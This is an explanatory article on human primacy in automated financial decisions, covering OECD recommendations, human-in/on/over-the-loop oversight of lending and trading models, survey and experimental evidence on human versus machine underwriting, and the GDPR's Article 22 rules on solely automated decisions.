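# Human primacy in automated financial decisions and how much human involvement is proportionate

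## What human primacy means and where the principle comes from

Human primacy is the principle that people should keep the final say over consequential decisions made with automated systems, and remain responsible for them. A decision is consequential if it substantially affects a person's money, access to services or legal position, such as when a bank refuses a loan, an insurer rejects a claim or a payment firm closes an account. Financial firms have automated parts of such decisions for decades, first with statistical credit scores and written rules, and later with machine learning models, which learn rules from past data.

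In financial policy, the phrase "human primacy" appears in two papers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Big Data in Finance* (2021) called for an emphasis on human primacy in lending. *Generative artificial intelligence in finance* (December 2023) repeated the call with the condition "w. proportionality". Proportionality here means matching the strength of human involvement and other controls to the risk, without demanding more than the aim requires. How much involvement is proportionate depends on where in a decision a person could step in, and an ordinary loan has several such places.

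### One loan application, from form to appeal

Suppose an applicant asks an online lender for £8,000. The figures here are invented, but the sequence is typical.

The lender first collects the application form, a file from a credit reference agency and perhaps several months of bank transactions. Staff have already decided which data the model may use. That choice matters because a model can infer a characteristic it was not given, such as gender from purchases, an example the OECD mentions. At this stage a person can also correct a single file, for instance when the agency has recorded someone else's missed payment.

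The model then turns the data into a score, here an estimated 9% probability that the applicant will default. Nobody handles the individual case at this step, but developers train the model, other staff validate it, and someone has to monitor it for drift. Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions no longer resemble the training data, as happened to many models in the COVID-19 crisis.

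Managers then decide the cut-off, whether or not they think of it as a decision. Suppose the lender earns £600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £5,400 on one that defaults. With a default probability of *p*, the loan makes money on average when (1 − *p*) × 600 is greater than *p* × 5,400, or when *p* is below 10%. The lender doesn't have to set the cut-off at 10% to use the model. A cautious lender will set it lower, and one that wants to grow may set it higher.

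This lender automatically approves applications below 8%, automatically refuses those above 12%, and sends those in between, known as its referral band, to an underwriter. The expected profit at 9% is only £60, and the expected loss at 11% is £60, so within the band the score gives little reason to decide either way and one more fact can be enough to decide. The underwriter rings the applicant and learns that she started a better-paid job two months ago, which her file does not yet show. If the underwriter approves the loan after the system recommended refusal, the decision is called an override.

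After the decision, the lender sends a notice. A refusal notice should give reasons, and many countries require them by law. A person can check whether the stated reasons are the real ones, but this is harder with a complex model. The OECD warned that lenders may struggle to interpret such a model's output and explain it to the people they turn down. A refused applicant may then appeal, and a staff member with the authority to change the result reviews the case.

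People can therefore intervene in this application by correcting the data, reviewing the case if it falls in the referral band, checking the notice and hearing the appeal. They also influence the decision on every application by choosing the data, approving the model and setting the cut-off. If the applicant had scored 5% or 15%, nobody would have looked at her case before the decision took effect. A lender can truthfully claim that people control its lending even if no employee sees most of the applications.

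### What the OECD asked for

The OECD's 2021 report says that AI should augment human capabilities and inform human judgement, acting as a "decision-aid instead of decision-maker". Taken literally, that phrase would rule out every automatic approval and refusal in the example above. The recommendation itself is softer, saying that emphasis on human primacy "may need to be placed", particularly in higher-value uses such as lending, which significantly affect consumers. The report also welcomes AI models in lending because they can cut the cost of underwriting and help people with little credit history to borrow. The recommendation is advice to policymakers that does not bind lenders, and it is better read as a general aim than as a ban on automatic decisions.

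In 2021, the OECD had already suggested proportionality, but for AI requirements in general rather than for human involvement specifically. It suggested that authorities apply their requirements according to how critical an application is and how it could affect consumers and markets. It also said, though later users of the term tend to forget this, that proportionality should not undermine basic safeguards for financial stability or the protection of investors and consumers.

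The 2023 paper covers generative AI (models that produce text, images or code on request) and includes both ideas in a diagram of possible policies. "Human primacy in decision-making (w. proportionality)" appears directly above a call for explicit accountability to a human, "irrespective of level of automation". According to the accompanying text, the degree of human involvement should depend on how critical the use is, but accountability stays with a human however much the firm automates. A lender may therefore need more human involvement than a firm that summarises documents for its own staff. Iota Kaousar Nassr, who drafted both papers, reused the two lines unchanged in her slides for the Bank of Finland, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance @ OECD* (Nassr, 2024).

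The fixed part, accountability to a human, is ambiguous. The OECD paper explains it as the accountability of "the actor deploying the model" for any harm the model causes. That actor will usually be a company, and the wording leaves open whether a named manager must answer as well or whether it is enough that the company pays. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, has settled this for the firms it regulates. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the firm and its senior managers are responsible for compliance, whether they built the system or bought it.

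### Final judgement, responsibility and recourse

Human primacy combines three things that a firm can provide separately. Final judgement is the power to decide a case or change the system's decision. Responsibility is the duty to answer to a regulator, a court or the customer for the outcome. Recourse is the affected person's means of getting an explanation, a human review and a correction.

An applicant with a 15% default score gets no human judgement before the refusal, but the lender is still responsible, and an appeal brings in human judgement afterwards. A lender whose underwriters personally sign every refusal but which hears no appeals gives its customers a human decision without recourse. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot where to invest makes the final judgement alone, but that is little protection by itself, since there may be nobody to turn to if the advice is bad. The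 Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that 80% of less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have turned to AI for help with their investments, while only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on such advice.

Of the three, responsibility is the one regulators have been least willing to scale down. In October 2026 the FCA and three other UK regulators published a joint statement on personal AI agents. An AI agent is a system that carries out several steps and takes actions, such as starting a payment, with limited human approval. According to the summary of the statement in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

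The people responsible for AI systems may not know enough to answer for them. In a 2026 survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, 81% of respondents relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most important third-party AI systems, Legal 500 reports. Only 24% claimed a deep understanding of those systems, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A senior manager can therefore be formally accountable for a model that nobody in the firm can explain. The OECD's fixed accountability does not solve this problem, but it gives the manager a reason to want better information before signing.

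Recourse falls between the other two forms of human involvement. The OECD paper suggests that customers may need a right to ask for human intervention, challenge the outcome and seek redress. It also mentions opting out of AI-assisted services and a mandatory human alternative. The 2021 report cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as a law that already grants human intervention. Recourse costs comparatively little because a lender can offer it to everyone but review only the cases of people who complain. However, it does not help people who do not know they can complain.

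### In, on and over the loop

The terms used to discuss final judgement come from control engineering, where the "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. A mortgage officer who signs off every loan before the offer goes out is in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system decides while a person monitors it and can intervene. A trader might watch an algorithm that breaks a large share order into small pieces, and pause it when prices start to jump. With a human over the loop, people set the system's aims and limits and review its overall results rather than individual cases. The fraud managers of a card company might choose the risk score at which the system blocks a payment, then check each month how much fraud it missed and how many honest customers it blocked.

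A single process can combine these arrangements. The lender in the example keeps an underwriter in the loop within the referral band and managers over the loop everywhere else. So the statement that a firm "has a human in the loop" means little unless it specifies which cases. The OECD paper uses the phrase loosely, for human involvement in general.

A human on the loop needs a working way to intervene, such as a kill switch, which shuts a model down when it crosses a preset limit. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 42% of banks had no defined kill switch in a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. SAS and Microsoft, which sponsored the research with FT Longitude, sell software to banks, and SAS's risk and compliance business gains from such findings. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with confident claims of oversight. The OECD called the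 kill switch a suboptimal last line of defence, because a bank that turns off a system in the middle of a market crisis may have to do without it when it needs it.

AI agents make it hardest to keep a human in the loop. If an agent takes forty small steps to complete a task, a person who approves each one saves little work. The *Summary of AI roundtables* (Bank of England, 2026), which covers three roundtables the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025, records that the rise of agentic AI challenged the concept. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes, which would in effect move people from in the loop to over the loop. These firms would bear the cost of closer review, which may have influenced their views. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (Bank of England, 2026) record that members of the Consortium, which advises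 the Bank, thought firms might need controls such as predefined circuit breakers for certain higher-risk uses. A circuit breaker stops the system automatically under conditions people set in advance, so nobody has to notice the problem in time.

### Three meanings of proportionality

"Proportionality" is used in finance for at least three different things, and people who agree on the word may disagree about what it permits.

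Proportionality in the OECD's 2023 paper fairly clearly means matching controls to risk, since the paper refers to the criticality of the use. Wrongly refusing a mortgage does more damage than sending a badly worded marketing email, so mortgage decisions deserve more human attention. A 2026 Hong Kong study applies the same idea in more detail. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that the study asks institutions to fit human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. Autonomy here means how far the system can decide or act before a person must approve.

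Bank supervisors also speak of proportionality when they match rules to a firm's size and systemic importance, meaning how much its failure would harm the financial system. They may expect a global bank to run its own model-validation department but allow a small credit union to hire an outside reviewer. This makes practical sense because supervisors who concentrate on the largest firms will reach most of the important AI systems. In the 2026 UK survey, the ten largest respondents accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

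In law, a measure is proportionate if it is suitable, meaning it helps achieve a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning nothing less burdensome would work as well; and balanced, meaning its burden does not outweigh its benefit. For example, a rule that a person must review every loan refusal is suitable if reviewers catch wrongful refusals. It is unnecessary if reviewing only the refusals that applicants appeal would catch as many, and unbalanced if the cost makes lenders stop offering small loans.

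Rules proportionate to a firm's size can differ from rules proportionate to risk. A small lender might use an opaque model to refuse thousands of applicants with poor credit histories. It should get light rules based on its size, but strong review based on the risk to applicants, since a wrongful refusal by a small lender leaves a person no better off than one by a large bank. Risk is the better guide for human primacy, which concerns what happens to the affected person. Size should affect how a firm organises the review more than whether a review takes place. Nassr lists proportionality and risk-based supervision as separate concepts behind AI rules in finance, which suggests that regulators also distinguish between them.

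### How much of financial decision-making runs without people

The OECD wrote in 2023 that the use of end-to-end automated AI in financial markets, without any human intervention, was still largely in the development phase. In the third joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of the 118 responding firms already used AI.

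Those firms described 55% of their AI uses as having some degree of automated decision-making. About 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions but is designed to have human oversight of critical or ambiguous ones, much like the referral band. Only 2% were fully autonomous. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *About AI In Financial Services* (2026) gives the 24% as a share of all AI uses, whereas Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* gives it as a share of the uses with automated decision-making, which would be about 13% of all uses. On either reading, partial automation is far more common than full autonomy.

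The newest survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published with the FCA on 26 October 2026. Of its 196 respondents, 86% used AI. Legal 500 cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out. Only 2% (about two firms) had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin adds that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

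The regulators' 2% figures for 2024 and 2026 are not comparable, because the first is a share of AI uses and the second is a share of firms and covers only agents. Neither counts decisions. One automatic credit model at a large lender is a single use at a single firm, but it may refuse more people in a week than all the underwriters at a small bank see in a year. A plain scorecard with a fixed cut-off might not count as AI in such a survey, though its refusals can be just as final. The share of financial decisions that no person looks at is therefore probably well above 2%, but we cannot tell from these surveys how far above.

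Other surveys give very different results:

| Survey | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, October 2026 | 105 UK firms with full responses | 80% have AI agents; 2% have agents with broad autonomy |
| Hong Kong study, January to July 2026 | Financial institutions in Hong Kong | 13% use agentic AI; 56% plan to |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026 | Financial services firms | 62% have AI agents; 93% of those give them autonomy |
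| FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 2026 | 300 banking leaders in 31 countries | 299 use AI in credit and risk decisions; 76% expect autonomous ones at scale by 2031 |

The Cloud Security Alliance figures, which CIO Dive reported, imply that about 58% of financial firms run agents with some autonomy. The gap between that and the UK's 2% is too wide for geography to explain. "Broad autonomy" and "autonomy" are different thresholds, and an agent that may reorder its own tasks but cannot move money could meet one threshold but not the other. Readers need to know what the agents were allowed to do before they can use such a number to judge whether people are still in charge.

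Trading has the same difficulty. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Yet in 2021 the OECD had already described algorithms that identify and execute trades without human intervention. Both can be true if a firm's staff choose what to buy and sell, while its software carries out orders or follows a strategy that people have approved.

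Automation of financial decisions appears to be increasing, though its current extent is less clear. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. In a survey paid for by software vendors, 76% of banks expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, though this is a forecast. IT-Online reports that only 18% of the banks in the same survey have fully operational governance for the AI they already use.

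## The reasons for human judgement, and the case for letting the machine decide

Whether a person should make the final decision in a financial case depends on what that person adds. Defenders of human primacy give five main reasons: the applicant's file is incomplete, conditions change, someone has to answer for the outcome, people deserve a hearing, and the public won't trust a system that has no human involvement. Researchers have tested some of the factual claims behind these reasons, mostly in lending. Some of the reasons require a person to be involved before the decision takes effect, while an appeal afterwards would satisfy others.

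### Facts that are not in the file

The most familiar argument for human judgement is that a person should make the decision, or at least be able to change it, because a model uses only recorded data, which omits some facts that bear on repayment, and a person can find those facts and weigh them well. The underwriter who rang an applicant and heard about her new job did this.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the third with 428 trade creditors, firms that supply goods to business customers and let them pay later. All received credit scores and recommended credit limits from a neural network. The researchers randomly gave half the firms a slider that let staff raise or lower a customer's recommended limit to reflect what they knew. The other half got only the model's figures.

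Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among the firms with the slider. This is modest evidence, because a payment counted as a default as soon as it was overdue, and two months is too short to show much about eventual losses. The gain came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones with accounts, the model alone did just as well. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion made payment performance worse. Staff may have taken that risk deliberately, since the published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports that firms with the slider also gained more future sales.

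Human judgement helped where staff knew something that the model's data did not contain. That advantage can disappear when a lender adds a new source of data, so a reason for review that was sound a year earlier may no longer apply.

More recent work on small-business loans supports the same conclusion. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a financial technology company whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the recommendation when they used soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to quantify, such as a family's willingness to help or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when their own interests differed from the lender's. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers decided more accurately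 and more fairly when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's advice rather than accept it automatically.

An appeal can often supply the missing fact just as well, since the applicant usually knows about her new job. It works if the lender explains in the refusal notice what counted against her and if a delay does little harm. It does not correct mistakes in the applicant's favour, because applicants don't appeal against loans they should not have got. To catch those mistakes, a lender has to review approvals before it pays out.

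### Conditions unlike the training data

A model can suddenly become less accurate when conditions change, and people can notice and adjust before anyone has enough new data to retrain it. Defenders of human primacy conclude that people should keep the power to decide, and the COVID-19 pandemic tested their argument.

Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, examined American car loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. Both lenders automated more of their lending above certain credit score cutoffs than below them. At a score of 720, for example, the probability that a Nissan loan was automated jumped by 16 percentage points. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are similar, so a difference in their default rates probably comes from the method of approval.

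Khoei found no significant difference in default rates before the pandemic. After it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months. Khoei attributes this to credit scores temporarily inflated by government relief. Underwriters discounted the scores and made smaller, shorter loans, while the automated systems went on lending as before. Interest rates on the automated loans also rose, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

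The 14.3-point gap applies only to the loans whose method of approval changed at one of these credit-score lines, about 8.5% of the total, because Khoei's technique attributes the whole change in defaults at the line to them. Across all the loans near the line, the gap is roughly one percentage point. The gap at the lines later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models. Khoei also compared whole lenders. At 36 months, defaults at fully automated lenders had risen 2.6 points more than at lenders that also used underwriters.

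In Italy, lenders that relied less on AI also changed course, but in the opposite direction. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, uses records of 124 banks and 170,645 firms from 2019 and 2020. It compares what the same firm obtained from different banks in the same quarter, which separates the banks' willingness to lend from the firm's need for money. Nine of the banks used AI in credit scoring at the start of the period and 14 at the end.

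In normal times, firms that had long relationships with banks without AI scoring saw their credit grow more slowly and paid more for it, probably because a firm finds it hard to leave a bank that knows it well. Banks with AI scoring penalised long relationships less and offered better terms overall. When the pandemic came, banks without AI scoring increased their lending to established customers by 1.36% and cut their rates by 0.09 percentage points. Banks with AI scoring did not change their terms significantly, so their advantage disappeared.

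Gambacorta and colleagues could observe which banks had invested in AI but not who decided each loan. Their result therefore compares types of bank rather than human and machine decisions, since a bank with AI scoring may still have plenty of loan officers. Even so, in both the Italian and American evidence, lenders relying more on people responded to the crisis sooner. The American underwriters became stricter, while the Italian banks became more generous, so an applicant can't count on human flexibility working in her favour.

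Appeals are nearly useless against this kind of failure, because people who receive loans they cannot repay don't complain at the time, and a refused applicant can't tell that the model has gone wrong for thousands of others. The argument supports having people over the loop with the authority to tighten the limits or suspend the model, and keeping enough trained underwriters to take over some of the work. Khoei found that lenders using both methods cut their automated share by only 2.6 percentage points during the pandemic, and suggests that underwriters had no spare capacity and that new ones took too long to hire and train.

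### Someone who answers for the outcome

Financial regulation works partly by threatening people with consequences. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) point out that fines, lost pay and public shaming have little effect on an AI system. For the threat to work, a human has to face it.

Dirk Zetzsche, Douglas Arner, Ross Buckley and Brian Tang, the four lawyers who wrote that article, also argue in a shorter version, *Regulating AI in Finance*, that outside supervision alone cannot control these systems. Supervisors know less about an algorithm than its developers and users do, a new data source can alter its results, and several systems can interact in unexpected ways. The lawyers therefore want regulators to work through people inside the firm.

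Zetzsche and colleagues would use personal responsibility regimes, which make named senior managers answer to the regulator for a defined part of the business. The UK has applied one to banks since 2016, and Australia and Hong Kong have similar rules. Zetzsche and colleagues argue that a manager under such a regime is responsible for staff, outside contractors and IT, including AI, and cannot escape that responsibility by saying that the model was a black box whose workings nobody could understand. The manager's defence is to show due diligence, meaning proper investigation of the system before and during its use. Zetzsche and colleagues would add explicit duties to investigate and explain AI systems and, in some firms, an independent committee to review them.

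They call this "putting the human in the loop", but they use the phrase in a different sense from the one used here. The manager may never see an application, and the scheme allows automatic refusals as long as someone answers for the system that produced them. The argument from responsibility therefore doesn't require a person to be involved before each decision.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what can go wrong with such arrangements in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which draws on accidents in aviation and nuclear power. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame for events they had little control over, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

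Her objection applies most clearly to junior reviewers. If an underwriter has two minutes for each file and a target for agreeing with the model, their signature on a wrongful refusal shows very little about who caused it, but it gives the firm someone to name as responsible. Adding a person to every decision can therefore make accountability worse, because it shifts attention from the managers who chose the model and the workload to the employee who signed.

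Senior managers are better placed, since they can refuse to buy a system, pay for tests or shut it down. That is a good reason to prefer the lawyers' version of responsibility to a rule that someone must sign each case. But it does not fully answer Elish, because most firms in the 2026 UK survey relied on their suppliers' assurances, and a manager in that position has less control than their seniority suggests. The due diligence defence does not remove the difficulty either, because a manager who made every reasonable check may be free of blame while the applicant has still lost the loan. The firm should therefore owe the applicant a remedy whether or not any manager was at fault.

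### Dignity and the chance to object

Some defenders of human primacy would keep it even if machines made fewer mistakes. They hold that deciding someone's prospects by calculation alone ignores that a person is more than a collection of data points, and that decisions with serious consequences should not be made this way. In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that human dignity cannot be reduced to calculation. They propose firm limits on high-stakes automation that a person's nominal consent could not lift, and they worry about opaque systems acting as gatekeepers in areas including credit.

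This argument makes no claim about accuracy, so evidence about default rates cannot refute it. Its weakness is the assumption that a human decision treats the applicant as an individual. An underwriter who adds up points on a scorecard also judges her by the record of people who resemble her. A branch manager who dislikes her accent treats her as an individual in one sense, but shows her little respect. She can reasonably want someone to listen to her, give the real reasons for the decision and change it if she is right.

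A good appeal provides all of that. It leaves automatic approvals in place, and few applicants would find those insulting. But the appeal has to be real, and it relies on the refused applicant, who may lack the time or confidence to use it. It also comes too late when the harm is immediate. A person whose bank closes her only account may miss her rent before anyone hears her complaint, so respect for her requires a person to be involved before the account is closed. Those who think a machine should never refuse anyone a home loan will also want a person involved before a refusal, but they must accept that all applicants near the approval threshold will then wait for an underwriter.

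### Public trust

The argument from trust is that firms should involve a human in decisions because finance depends on public confidence, and people have more confidence in a decision when a human takes part. Even if people do, this justifies involving a human only if the human also makes the decision more trustworthy. A bank could put an adviser in front of an unchanged algorithm and gain public confidence without making its decisions any more trustworthy.

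People's behaviour also complicates the second premise. Most of the UK's younger, less experienced investors have already turned to AI for help, so the lack of a human adviser has not kept them away. They may still want a person when something goes wrong. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studies whether human involvement in investment advice benefits customers, which is a better starting point than asking people whom they trust. The researchers worked with a large European savings bank to produce advice from AI alone and from AI with a human. Investment advice is an easier case than a loan refusal because the customer can ignore it.

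Trust alone rarely requires a person to approve each case. A prompt and honest appeals process may earn more trust than an approval customers never see. If customers value human review only because they believe the reviewer can change the outcome, a firm that advertises it without giving reviewers that power is misleading them.

### The case for letting the machine decide

Supporters of automation compare the machine with the underwriter who would otherwise decide. People are inconsistent, slow and sometimes discriminatory. If a model makes fewer mistakes and applies the same standard to everyone, a human veto brings back the faults the model removed. On this view, the veto can harm the applicants it is supposed to protect.

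*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) found that automated credit scoring appeared to raise profits by roughly $1,000 a loan at a large American car-finance company. About half the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers, and the rest from offering larger or otherwise more generous loans to safer ones. Better prediction can therefore help applicants as well as exclude them.

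*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison of human and machine. A large American car lender introduced an automated system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to either the system or its underwriters, so neither got the easier applicants. The lender split about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and made some 140,000 loans, according to slides from a Philadelphia Federal Reserve conference (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021).

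The underwriters' loans earned a 26.4% profit, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2%. The machine's loans also defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points, or 6.8%. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the machine's performance stayed fairly stable.

This finding casts doubt on the usual practice of sending difficult cases to people. The referral band in the earlier example contains the applications for which the score is least informative. Jansen and colleagues' results suggest that these may be the cases underwriters handle worst if they have only the same file. The suppliers in Costello's experiment did better because they dealt with their customers and knew things about them. A car lender's underwriter typically receives an application through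 a dealer and never meets the borrower. Uncertainty in the score is therefore a poor reason for referral unless the underwriter can find out something new.

The underwriters did worse than the machine partly because of their incentives. The lender placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value, and underwriters competing with other lenders for business had a reason to favour risky loans just below that line. Among those loans, the default rate after 36 months was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'. A lender could narrow that gap without automation by changing how it rewards its underwriters.

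The experiment, the best in the field, also measures success from the lender's side. The machine's borrowers paid interest rates 44 basis points higher, so some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more. Only funded loans can default, so the default rates don't show how often the humans or the machine turned away creditworthy people, which is the error that human primacy is mainly meant to prevent.

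The evidence that automation reduces discrimination is more mixed than its advocates often suggest. When people applied for loans in person, an officer's prejudice could affect both approval and price. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) estimated that discrimination caused American mortgage lenders to reject between 0.74 million and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015. It found no such discrimination in approvals by fintech lenders, which take applications online and decide them largely by algorithm.

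On prices, however, Bartlett and colleagues found in that working paper that lenders charged Latino and Black borrowers 7.9 basis points more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. They studied loans whose default risk the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take over at set prices, so differences in rates beyond those prices should not reflect the borrower's risk. The published version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), puts the cost of such differences at over $450 million a year. Fintech lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on mortgages backed by the two companies, but smaller on some government-insured loans.

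Removing the loan officer thus seems to remove only one source of discrimination. A pricing algorithm can produce a racial gap without anyone's prejudice, for instance by charging more to people who are unlikely to shop around. A reviewer would not notice the gap in a single file, since 7.9 basis points on a £200,000 loan is £158 a year. It appears only when someone compares thousands of loans, so people over the loop are needed to catch this form of unfairness.

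Costello and colleagues also found that when several suppliers adjusted the recommended limit for the same customer in the same month, the spread of their adjustments was more than three times the average adjustment. The researchers see this as a sign that suppliers had private information. That may be partly right, but applicants would call the process inconsistent if their result depended on which employee opened the file.

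Simple arithmetic shows when a veto does harm. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions, known as the catch rate, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer does net harm when *f*, the share of correct decisions they spoil, exceeds 5.6%, or about one in 18. If the model is wrong in only 2% of cases, the limit falls to about one in 98. Better models therefore make universal review harder to justify, even if the reviewers are as good as before.

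The calculation is different for appeals. People are more likely to appeal a wrong decision, so the share of errors among appealed cases should be higher. If 30% of appealed decisions were wrong, the same reviewer could wrongly overturn up to 21% of the correct ones and still reduce the total number of mistakes. The formula treats all mistakes as equal, but some are worse than others, and one might accept several unprofitable loans to prevent one family from wrongly losing a home. Anyone who defends a veto on these grounds should be able to say how many of the lesser mistakes they would accept to prevent one of the more serious ones.

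Buckley and colleagues criticise people for giving too much weight to recent events. That tendency was an advantage in the spring of 2020, though it is a fault in a stable year. The car-loan experiment took place in a stable period, so its results give little guidance on how much human judgement a lender should keep in reserve for a crisis.

### What the reasons imply for different decisions

The case for an automatic decision is strong for a small consumer loan with a full credit file. An underwriter reading the same file is unlikely to improve on the model, and a refused applicant can supply missing facts on appeal. Approvals need even less individual attention, but someone should monitor whether defaults rise and whether some groups pay more than others.

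People have more to contribute in lending to small businesses. The owner's prospects may depend on a promised contract or family money that no database records, and a loan officer can ask about these before deciding. Officers whose pay depends on the number of loans they make should not have final approval of those loans, because that risks the conflict of interest found among the car underwriters.

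An insurer's refusal of a claim often depends on interpretation. Buckley and colleagues observe that financial law deliberately uses vague words such as "fair" and "reasonable", so that its meaning can adjust to circumstances. They doubt that AI alone can apply such words. They were writing about compliance work, but the point extends to a claim that depends on whether the policyholder took reasonable care. If the facts are clear and the insurer is going to pay, this reason for involving a person doesn't apply.

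A person has no time to review a card payment before the bank blocks it, because the money may be gone within seconds. The customer needs to be able to quickly reach someone who can release the payment. But a bank can usually wait a day before closing an account, unless fraud is under way, and the damage to a customer with no other account is a good reason for a person to review the decision first.

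In trading there is usually no applicant to hear, so the argument from dignity hardly applies. The arguments from changing conditions and responsibility matter more, and both support having people set the limits and hold the authority to stop the system, rather than having someone approve each order.

AI agents and language models need to be studied separately because they generate text and can read a whole file. The experiments with car lenders and trade creditors tested systems that scored or decided applications from structured data. A language model that summarises an applicant's letters might take in some of the soft information that has so far given loan officers their advantage. It might also invent a fact or be influenced by the applicant's writing style. Neither the car-loan results nor the pandemic results can show whether such a system needs a reviewer.

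## What the law requires before any judgement of proportionality

The law requires some human involvement, whatever a firm concludes about its costs and benefits. As of December 2026, people in the EU and the UK can generally demand a human review when a computer refuses their loan application. In the US, federal law entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal but not to a human review. These laws rarely require a person to act before the refusal takes effect, so the legal minimum consists mostly of recourse afterwards.

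### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, saw in it "a clear policy preference" for systems with a human in the loop. Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, is the provision closest to this preference. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan.

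Article 22 applies only if a firm makes a decision about someone, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on her or affects her to a similar degree.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its recitals (introductory notes) give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The example also shows that refusing most loans has a significant enough effect to meet the legal test. The firm has to judge the effect of other financial decisions itself. Closing someone's only bank account very probably affects them enough, while declining one card payment and releasing it a minute later probably does not.

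"Solely" is harder, because the article does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a firm cannot escape Article 22 with a token gesture, such as having an employee routinely pass on the system's result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Lawyers call this meaningful human involvement, meaning review by someone who also has the time and information to change the outcome. The guidelines don't bind courts, but a lender that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

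If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though the article is worded as a person's "right" not to be subject to such decisions. A lender therefore needs a valid exception before it starts using the system.

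There are three exceptions. The decision may be necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, a national or EU law may authorise it, or the person may have given explicit consent. Online lenders will find the contract exception the most convenient, but it is also the most open to dispute, because underwriters made lending decisions for a long time without automation. Under the authorities' guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method would do the same job. The argument that nothing else would work is reasonable for a lender that answers thousands of applications an hour, but much weaker for one that receives forty a day.

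An applicant does not freely consent to an automated decision if agreeing is the only way to get the loan. A lender can make her consent more genuine by offering a human decision as an alternative, but then it has to employ people to make those decisions.

A firm that relies on contract or consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same protections. A firm may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This restriction affects life insurers more than lenders.

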